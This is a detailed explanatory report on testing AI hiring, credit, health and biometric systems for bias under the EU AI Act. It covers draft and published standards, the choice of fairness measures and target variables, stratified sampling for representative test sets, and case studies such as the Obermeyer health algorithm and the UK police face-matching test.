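The Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality-management requirement. It concluded that the two differ fundamentally in purpose and in what they mean by "risk". A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

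### The two European drafts

Two of JTC 21's draft European standards, marked by the prefix "prEN", bear directly on bias testing. The first, prEN 18283, sets out concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN, it covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design. The second, prEN 18284, deals with the quality and governance of datasets. It defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, so it is more likely than the first to make "sufficiently representative" something a tester can calculate.

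The scope of prEN 18283 includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". An employer might specify that it prefers applicants without career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. If the phrase is read literally, the employer could argue that the standard does not cover this effect because the employer wanted it. The finished standard ought to close this gap, since the scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, and Article 10 of the Act covers prohibited discrimination whether or not anybody wanted it. Whether the gap has been closed is one of the first things to check in the finished text.

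*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) outlined both drafts as they stood on 25 June 2025. James Davenport, of the University of Bath, convenes the working group that writes them. The dataset draft covered every stage from planning, collection and labelling to release, maintenance and retirement. Its chapter on using datasets stressed the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test records must differ from training records in substance, not just be stored in a separate file. If an applicant sent nearly the same CV to two employers and the developer trained on one copy, testing on the other would overstate the tool's performance.

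The bias draft had chapters on how bias appears, how to manage and assess it, how to reduce it, and how to reduce its impact where it remains. The part on assessment included a heading for measures of bias, beside which Davenport had written "help welcomed". The project was less than eight months old, since DIN dates its start to November 2024, but the gap was serious because, without measures, a provider can follow every other chapter and still not know whether its system passes.

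The group had also left out the conditions for processing sensitive personal data to look for bias, which were then in Article 10(5) and are now in Article 4a. Davenport's reasons were that the provision grants a conditional permission rather than imposing a requirement, and that the committee lacked precedents and specific knowledge, in particular of how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The draft therefore gives testers no help with the data that most group comparisons need.

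Progress since then has been slow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that experts had reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development.

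The public enquiry on prEN 18283 has probably opened, since DIN offers an English version dated November 2026 and national bodies normally release a draft in this form for comment. DIN's project page gives no closing date, so anyone who wants to comment would need to ask their national body. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a two-month German enquiry on a related draft, from 11 September to 11 November. The dataset standard seems to be further behind, since DIN listed no draft of it in August.

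Comments may not change the first edition. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure to speed up the AI standards. If a draft passes its enquiry vote, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. A failed vote need not cause a long delay either. The quality-management draft failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and received 1,288 comments, but it was published as a finished standard by July. At that pace the bias standard could appear around the middle of 2027, a few months before the duties for hiring, credit and benefits apply in December. The Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard in those months.

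### What the published documents ask for

Testers can already draw on several published documents. The broadest is ISO/IEC TR 24027, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2021. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, finds that the report describes 23 types of bias and ways to assess and treat them.

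The report also describes several fairness metrics, but a tester must still decide which one matters. The hiring tool in the worked example meets equality of opportunity (equal true positive rates) and predictive equality (equal false positive rates) but fails demographic parity (equal selection rates).

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), numbered TS 12791, is closer to a working procedure. It covers systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number, from planning to disposal. Early steps include identifying the people affected, choosing data sources and setting acceptance criteria. Testing includes static tests of the data and dynamic tests of the running system. Later steps cover monitoring and changes in the outside world, such as a new kind of applicant. A separate chapter covers systems that several organisations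 build together, which is common when a vendor adapts another company's model.

CEN and CENELEC adopted TS 12791 in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, their members are to say whether it could become a full European standard. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) find that the specification avoids directly addressing the central question of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

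IEEE 7003, from the engineers' association IEEE, is also about process. Its central tool is a "bias profile", a running record of a team's decisions about bias over the life of a system. The standard also calls for developers to state the limits within which they designed and validated an algorithm. A buyer can compare those limits with the intended setting of use. If a tool was validated on applications for office jobs in one country, for example, the buyer has little reason to trust it for warehouse jobs in another.

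In Special Publication 1270, released in March 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history, from statistical and computational bias and from human bias. A team that checks only its data and code can miss systemic and human bias, for instance when recruiters trust a hiring tool's scores for one group and second-guess them for another. NIST issued the publication as guidance and described it in the title as a step "towards" a standard.

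Federal policy has since moved away from this work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the broader guide that uses the same three categories of bias. The bias the plan addresses is mostly political slant in AI models' answers. Testers can still use the 2022 analysis, but under this policy they have little reason to expect NIST to turn it into a detailed standard for hiring or credit.

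ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is the most specific about statistics. It applies to biometric systems, which recognise people by their face, fingerprints or other physical traits. It requires testers to estimate and report how performance varies between demographic groups. The two main errors they measure are a false match, in which the system takes two people for the same person, and a false non-match, in which it fails to recognise someone it should. The standard also gives guidance on assigning people to groups, including by physical measurements, and on reporting statistical tests of the differences.

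ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general part of the same series, includes a rule of thumb called the rule of 30, under which a tester needs to observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of people, that takes about 3,000 independent attempts, and comparing groups takes that many from each group. The hiring tool in the worked example missed only 12 qualified applicants from group B, fewer than the rule requires.

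Biometric testers can be this exact partly because they know whether two photographs show the same person, whereas whether a job applicant is "qualified" depends on somebody's judgement. Testers of hiring and benefits systems can use the same reasoning about sample size, but no standard can give them equally reliable labels.

| Document | Measure | Limit on group differences |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Describes several, requires none | None |
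| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | No single required measure | The organisation sets acceptance criteria |
| IEEE 7003 | No single required measure, mainly a process | None |
| NIST SP 1270 | No required measure, guidance only | None |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Biometric performance by group | None |

A buyer therefore learns little about the size of any gap from a vendor's statement that it "follows" one of these documents. The buyer also needs to know which measure the vendor used, whose data it tested on, and what result it would have treated as a failure.

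More documents for particular fields may follow. In February 2026 ETUC reported a ballot on a proposed ISO/IEC specification that covers bias when healthcare organisations buy, introduce and monitor AI. A document written for one field can list typical harms and data problems that a general standard has to leave unspecified.

### Who decides what counts as fair

The choice of measure can decide whether a product passes. The tool in the worked example would pass if prEN 18283 required equal true positive rates, but fail if it required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Choosing between these measures means deciding how far an employer should be held responsible for differences between groups in the share of applicants who are qualified, which is a political and legal question as much as a technical one.

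Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act hands such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the questions themselves, and they may not find consensus among companies, campaigners and governments. The resulting standard could be too vague to help anyone, or too rigid for the variety of systems and values it has to cover.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It objected that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21, whom they worked for or what they said in meetings, and that large companies dominated the work. It relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2016 ruling that harmonised standards are part of EU law and its 2024 ruling that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations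 and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts and minutes. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would shut out the companies that build AI systems and know how they work. Their expertise is a fair reason not to exclude those companies, but it is a much weaker reason not to name them.

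On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and the results may not be fully representative. If 74 of the 146, the smallest possible majority, came from those groups and everyone who did not answer worked in industry, the groups would make up only 38% of the whole committee. That extreme is unlikely, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a list of members and their affiliations. A head count also does not show who writes the text of the standards.

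The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing the content of standards. It also encourages the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and makes several suggestions. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, a narrower question than whether private committees should be making these choices.

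Defenders of the system make a good practical argument that somebody has to settle the details, and that a parliament is badly placed to write sample-size rules or revise them every few years. Davis and Schmidt accept that standards can draw on expertise, adapt faster than legislation and give companies legal certainty. Standards also remain subordinate to the law. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, and member states and the European Parliament can object to one it has cited.

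These checks work best when a standard plainly misses a legal requirement. They work less well when the choice is between two defensible measures, because the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that satisfies the law. Such a choice needs scrutiny while the draft can still be changed, which is when access is most limited. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but this duty begins only when a standard is cited. Until then, CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with the bodies taking part, and DIN charged at least €173.40 for the risk-management draft during its public enquiry.

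## Defining the decision, the people affected and the possible harm

A tester should write a specification before collecting any data. It should state which decision the system's output feeds, which result counts as favourable, who is exposed to the system, which groups it could harm and how, and whom to compare them with. It should also state what the system is meant to predict and whether the test covers a model, a product or a whole procedure. Any of these choices can change whether the system passes, so a tester who makes them after seeing the results can often find a version of the test that the system passes.

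### The decision and the favourable result

The hiring tool in the worked example recommends 50% of group A and 38% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. Suppose three employers buy it and receive identical applications. The first invites everyone the tool recommends and rejects everyone else, so its impact ratio for interviews is also 0.76. The second treats the recommendation only as advice. Its recruiters read the remaining applications and invite another 50 people from group A and 24 from group B, bringing the totals to 550 of 1,000 and 100 of 200, a ratio of 0.91. The third has room for 50 interviews and invites the highest scorers, 46 from group A and 4 from group B, which gives a ratio of 0.43.

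The vendor's figure of 0.76 is correct for the tool's recommendations, but it is accurate for interviews at only one of the three customers. A specification should therefore identify the outcome that matters to the applicant, here an invitation to interview, and include what happens to people the tool does not recommend.

For some systems, the favourable result is to be left alone. If a welfare office's program flags 2% of group A's claims for investigation and 3% of group B's, the shares left alone are 98% and 97%, and the impact ratio is 0.99, which is close to parity. Yet group B's claims are 50% more likely to be flagged. When the harm is rare, the tester should compare the groups' rates of harm.

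The ICO also warns against reducing a complex decision to yes or no. A lender that tests only its approval decisions for bias would not detect that it offers one group loans on harsh terms.

The specification should also state the tool's purpose, because a tool that does its job badly can still look fair. For example, a tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms used to screen CVs. Several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

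### The people exposed and the comparison group

The 1,200 people in the worked example all submitted an application. Suppose the form asks for a timed video answer, and the website's logs show that 1,050 people from group A and 300 from group B started it. Of those who started, the tool recommended 48% of group A and 25% of group B, so the ratio falls from 0.76 to 0.53. People who read the advertisement but decided not to apply leave no record. To find out about them, a tester has to look outside the employer's data, for instance by comparing the applicants with local people who hold the right qualifications, or by asking disability groups what puts people off applying.

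A system can also affect people who never deal with it. The ICO's example is a system that manages childcare benefits, which affects the children as well as the claimants.

For each group at risk, the specification should describe how the harm might arise, because that determines what data the test needs. A tool that marks down gaps in employment may harm mothers and people who have been ill, so the test set needs enough CVs with such gaps. A tool that recognises only domestic diplomas may harm applicants who studied abroad, and a comparison by sex could easily miss this harm. The harm also grows with the vendor's market share, because a wrongly rejected applicant gains little by applying elsewhere if most employers in the industry use the same tool.

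The choice of comparison group can make a gap appear or disappear. Suppose the applications in the worked example were for two different jobs.

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate scheme | 50 of 250 (20%) | 22 of 110 (20%) |
| Customer service | 450 of 750 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |

Within each job, the tool recommends the same share of both groups. The overall gap exists because more than half of group B applied for the job that is harder to get. Comparing people who applied for the same job is usually the better test of the tool and closer to the legal idea of a comparable situation. But it would hide a harm if the employer's website had steered people from group B away from the customer service job, so a tester who suspects steering needs both comparisons.

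Comparing contact rates within a job category can also reveal a gap. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. In the childcare category, recruiters contacted a larger share of the available men than of the available women. A head count would probably still show them contacting plenty of women, because women own 63.7% of the CVs in that category. Women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of 87 job categories.

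### Testing the model or the whole procedure

A model turns an application into a score. A product adds the software around the model, such as the program that extracts text from a CV, and settings such as the default cut-off. The whole procedure also includes the people who act on the output. The model, the product and the whole procedure can give different results.

Since 2023, Jobindex's recruiters have started each job with a list of 100 candidates that an algorithm recommends. They can work through the list or skip it and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared the two methods across 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each method, they divided the share of available women contacted by the share of available men contacted.

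| Way of working | Women's contact rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top candidates, as if contacted automatically) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The algorithm fails the four-fifths rule, which Kaya and Bogers use only as an illustration, while both procedures with recruiters pass. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they chose from it and 0.88 for the people they later found by searching.

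This is good evidence that a test of the algorithm alone would have misjudged the procedure. The evidence that the list made recruiters fairer is weaker. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use it, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The two averages are only 0.04 apart, although the paper's text gives the difference as 0.063. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired.

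People do not always correct a biased system. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI help chose equally across groups. Jobindex's recruiters could ignore the list and run their own searches, and their screens hid names and photographs. An employer whose recruiters have two minutes per applicant and see little beyond a score should not expect the same benefit.

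Where possible, an organisation should test both the model and the procedure. Testing the procedure measures what happens to applicants, and testing the model helps to find the cause of a gap between groups. A vendor can usually test only the model, because the recruiters work for its customers.

### Choosing what to predict

The target variable is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better.

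In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*). These programmes gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

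The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, so they could compare each score with the patient's health and treatment costs.

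At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

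The gap arose because the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs, which its maker treated as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore ranked them below equally ill white patients, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

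A test of predictive accuracy would have passed the algorithm. One such test asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group:

average outcome at score R, Black patients = average outcome at score R, white patients

With cost as the outcome, this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With the number of illnesses as the outcome, the equation did not hold. A tester who didn't question the choice of target variable would have run only the first test. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost was easy to measure reliably.

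Cost was an understandable choice because the programme aimed partly to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and most of the industry did the same. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
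|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only moderately in how well they found expensive or ill patients, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The doctors who made the enrolment decisions did little to correct the ranking. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

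*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide, which partly addresses this limitation, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers changed the algorithm's target to an index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

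A specification should therefore state the quality that matters and the recorded outcome that stands in for it, and explain why the two might differ between groups. Testing against several stand-ins is safer than relying on one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a test against a single stand-in is brittle and may approve an algorithm that mainly predicts something impermissible, such as a person's sex. An employer could test whether its tool's score predicts sex better than it predicts any of three stand-ins: performance reviews, work samples and length of service.

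Past decisions can also distort the outcome a model is trained to predict. If a care programme works, the patients it helped will look healthy in the records, and a model trained on those records may score similar patients as low-risk, so that they miss out on the programme. The model should instead predict what would happen to patients without the programme. One remedy is to train it only on patients who did not receive the help. This works if the data include the factors that guided the original decisions and if some comparable patients were not helped.

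Developers who leave this step to an AI assistant may miss the problem. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, the five newest models handled the problem correctly in 23% of child-welfare answers, 2% of healthcare answers and 78% of employment answers. In 57% of child-welfare answers, these five models mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of answers from all the models were correct.

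### Who knows the setting

Usually, no single organisation has all the information a specification needs. The provider knows how the model works, what it predicts and which data went into it, while the deployer knows who applies, where it sets the cut-off and what its recruiters do with a score. The ICO advises buyers to ask the vendor which demographic groups were in the training data, what bias it has found or expects, and which fairness tests it has run. A vendor could also ask its customers how many applicants they reject without reading the application.

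The people affected know things that the two companies may not have recorded, such as which question on a form makes a disabled applicant give up. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus recommend developing predictive systems with the people they are likely to affect. The ICO suggests focus groups, citizens' juries and talks with representatives such as trade unions. It adds that participants need to know what the system can and cannot do.

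*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's list of required documentation into 488 questions for recruitment. The table paraphrases eight of them and answers them for an imagined employer that uses the tool in the worked example.

| Question | Possible answer | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| What task does the system perform? | It recommends applicants for interview, and a recruiter reads the rest | Provider and deployer |
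| Who is likely to apply? | About 1,200 people a year, a sixth of them from group B and many with foreign diplomas | Deployer |
| Does the target represent the purpose? | Only partly: it is a manager's review after one year, and managers may underrate group B | Both, and employees |
| Could other variables stand in for protected characteristics? | Employment gaps, postcode and name of university | Provider, and people affected |
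| How would biased output affect later steps? | Recruiters spend less time on applicants the tool does not recommend | Deployer |
| Do rejected applicants drop out of future data? | Yes, because only people the employer hires receive a review | Both |
| Do the test data reflect the region and its qualifications? | Not yet: all the test CVs list domestic diplomas | Provider and deployer |
| Do the data allow for differences in how people present themselves? | Unknown: the test CVs predate the wide use of chatbots | Provider, and applicants |

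The tester can use the last two answers to decide what data to collect next, so it helps to answer the questions early, when a gap in the test set is still easy to fill.

Punzi and colleagues developed the questions with a bank's software and compliance teams. Applicants and civil society groups did not take part, and the researchers have not yet evaluated the questions with users in practice. Some questions cite Article 10(5), which Article 4a has replaced.

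A written specification also helps outsiders check a test. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, notes that most providers will assess their own systems. Under Article 77 of the Act, equality bodies named by their governments can request the documentation. If the documentation is insufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange further tests.

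### Settings a provider cannot foresee

Providers object that they cannot foresee every setting. A vendor with 500 customers cannot study every customer's applicants, and some customers will use the tool in ways the vendor did not expect.

Article 10(4) of the AI Act ties the data requirements to the intended purpose that the provider states, so a vendor does not have to test its tool for every setting. It could limit the tool to office jobs in Germany and Austria, CVs in German and employers whose recruiters read every application. It would then need test data for that setting, and an employer hiring for a warehouse in Spain would be warned that the results do not apply to it. The vendor would have a smaller market, which seems reasonable if it has tested the product for only part of the market.

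Even if a provider states a narrow purpose, Article 9 also requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A busy employer may well start rejecting everyone the tool does not recommend, even if the provider advises against this in the manual. The provider should test how this would affect each group, and perhaps design the product so that recruiters must open an application before they can reject it.

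The reply works less well for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that some vendors use to read and score CVs. The supplier of such a model may have no interest in hiring, so the duty to test for that setting falls on the vendor that builds the hiring product. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Act entitles the vendor only to high-level information about the model, while fuller details of the training process and design choices go to the authorities. Under the Act, the two companies are supposed to agree in writing on whatever else is necessary, but a small vendor has little bargaining power against a large AI company, and the official template terms for such agreements have not appeared. The vendor can still run its finished product on realistic applications and compare the results. If it finds a gap, it may be unable to tell whether its own instructions to the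 model or the model itself caused it.

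## Building a representative test set

Once the specification establishes whom a system affects, the tester needs records of such people. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, and a vendor may describe its own data the same way. "Representative" has at least three meanings, and a test set can be representative in one sense but not another.

### Three meanings of "representative"

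A test set can include each group in the same proportion as in the target population. It can cover every relevant group and condition, such as CVs with foreign diplomas. Or it can contain enough cases from each group to estimate reliably how the system treats that group.

A perfect miniature can still contain too few cases. Suppose 4% of an employer's applicants belong to a small ethnic group, C. Of these, 30% are qualified, and the hiring tool recommends 80% of the qualified ones. A tester who draws 1,000 applicants at random gets about 40 members of group C, of whom about 12 are qualified. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

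margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of people used to calculate it. If the tester drew many samples of this size, the true rate would lie within the margin of the measured rate in about 95% of them. With p = 0.8 and n = 12, the margin is 23 percentage points.

The formula is rough for so few people, and here it puts the upper limit above 100%. If the tool recommends 10 of the 12, the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 55% to 95%. By either method, the test can't distinguish a tool that works well for group C from one that misses four in ten of the group's qualified applicants.

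Solving the formula for n gives the number of people needed for a chosen margin.

| Margin for group C's true positive rate | Qualified members needed | Members needed | Random applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 points | 12 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 62 | 207 | 5,175 |
| 5 points | 246 | 820 | 20,500 |
| 2.5 points | 984 | 3,280 | 82,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Estimating the selection rate takes fewer, because it uses every member of the group, not just the qualified ones. With 40 members and a selection rate of 38%, the margin is 15 points. Testing intersectional groups takes a far larger sample. If a tenth of group C are women over fifty, the random sample of 1,000 contains about four of them, of whom perhaps one is qualified.

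### Sampling more from small groups

Few testers can collect 20,500 applications and establish who is qualified. The usual solution is stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. A tester limited to 2,000 applications could take 820 from group C and 1,180 from everyone else.

| | Random sample of 2,000 | Stratified sample of 2,000 |
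|---|---|---|
| Members of group C | 80 | 820 |
| Qualified members of group C | 24 | 246 |
| Margin for group C's true positive rate | 16 points | 5 points |
| Margin for the overall selection rate | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate for group C and only a slightly worse one overall. Group C makes up 41% of the sample, so its composition is very different from the applicant pool's, but that does not affect the rates within each group. A tester who compares group C's selection rate with everyone else's can use the counts as they are.

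Figures that combine the groups need weights. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. That is 0.04 / 0.41, or about 0.10, for group C and 0.96 / 0.59, or about 1.63, for everyone else. If the tool recommends 38% of group C and 50% of the others, the overall selection rate is 45.1% in the unweighted sample and 49.5% after weighting, which is the correct rate for the real pool. New York City's scoring rate would also need weights, because it depends on the median score of the whole sample.

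A tester who already knows who is qualified might save money by drawing equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people from group C. That leaves the true positive rate correct but distorts precision, which depends on the base rate. If the tool wrongly recommends 20% of the unqualified applicants, its precision for group C would appear to be 80% when it is 63%. To correct this, the tester would have to weight the qualified and unqualified people back to their actual shares of the group, 30% and 70%.

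Weighting can't make up for having too few people from a group in the sample. If the sample includes only two applicants over sixty, giving each a weight of 100 makes them count as 200 people in the total, but the tester still has results for only two.

### From the target population to the test set

The tester first describes the target population precisely enough to know whom to look for, for example "everyone who applies for the employer's office jobs in Germany and Austria in 2027" rather than just "job applicants."

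The tester then needs a sampling frame, the list from which the sample can be drawn. For an employer, this is usually its database of past applications. That database leaves out people who gave up halfway through the form, people who applied through an agency, and anyone whose record the employer has deleted. It may also contain entries that don't belong, such as duplicate records for the same applicant.

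The tester then compares the frame with the target population, using any available outside information, such as labour-force statistics, website logs and the recruiters' plans. For the imagined employer, the comparison might look like this.

| | Expected in 2027 | In the 2026 database | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign diploma | 25% | 24% | Samples more if the group is too small to measure |
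| Applies from Austria | 20% | 2% | Asks the vendor for records from an Austrian customer |
| Over fifty | 15% | 15%, almost all in Germany | Looks for older Austrian applicants in particular |
| Gave up on the form | Unknown | None | Tests the form separately |

A check of one characteristic at a time would miss a gap like the one in the third row. Records borrowed from another customer fill it only if that customer's jobs and applicants are similar. Volunteers can also write CVs for the test, but theirs may be tidier than those of people who apply for five jobs in an evening. If the tester can't find suitable data for a group or place, the provider can still exclude that setting from the system's stated purpose.

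Test data must stay separate from training data, so the tester should split the records by person, with all of each person's records in one set. A vendor that sells to new customers should also hold out all records from some employers, since good results for employers in the training data are weak evidence of how the system will perform for new ones. Developers who check the test set after every change and keep the version that scores best are in effect training on it, and they need a fresh set for the final test.

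The documentation should give the source and dates of the records, the number of people in each group, the number with each outcome, the weights, and everyone the tester excluded and why. It should also say when the test set expires. A fixed date is simple, but the test set should expire sooner if the system is used in a new country, the form is redesigned or different kinds of people start to apply.

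### How benchmarks hid errors

A benchmark is a shared test set that many developers use to compare systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* that the make-up of a benchmark can hide bias in the systems tested on it. They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing face benchmark, IJB-A, and about 86% of another, Adience, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

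On the new benchmark, IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, for an overall error rate of about 12%. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rate for each group, the overall error rate would have been about 5%. A developer who saw only that number would have thought the product much better than it was and would not have known which groups it misclassified most often.

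Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face. In 2019 NIST published a much larger study of face recognition, which found that some algorithms were less accurate for women and people with darker skin. NIST also advised caution in drawing conclusions from the earlier research, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*.

### The British police face-matching test

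According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), British police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month in which software compares a picture of an unknown person with some 19 million custody photographs. The software lists possible matches, which a trained user and an investigating officer review. An error can therefore harm somebody in the database who merely resembles the person in the picture.

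The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software, which Cognitec makes. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and extras and some from the Police Cadets. The laboratory mixed the volunteers' reference photographs with about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. This is large-scale stratified sampling, since the six groups are not equal in size in the British population or among the people police arrest.

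The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and can discard those below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 92% of the searches for people in the database and produced no false matches. At 0.8, it found the right person in 99%, but 2.7% of the searches for people not in the database returned a match.

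| Group | Volunteers | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 82 | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 86 | 90.5% | 0.0% |

The false-match rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, which does not show the gap between Black women and Black men. The Home Office states that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, that success rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, the range in which the false matches occurred.

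The 9.9% figure for Black women has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The 60 women supplied roughly 590 photographs for these searches, if each supplied the average number. With one photograph from each of 590 women, the margin would have been about 2.4 points. Results for photographs of the same person tend to be similar, so ten photographs of one woman provide much less information than one photograph of each of ten women.

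The laboratory also weighted its results to show what would happen if the people police search for had the same demographic makeup as the census population or the people arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, the weighting changed who appeared at the top of the list in a false match.

| Make-up of the searches | Black women's share of false top matches | White men's share |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal groups | 37% | 4% |
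| Census | 15% | 16% |
| Arrests, 2020–22 | 9% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The fall from 37% to 9% supports this. But Black women make up only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation, so their share of the false matches is still about nine times their share of the searches.

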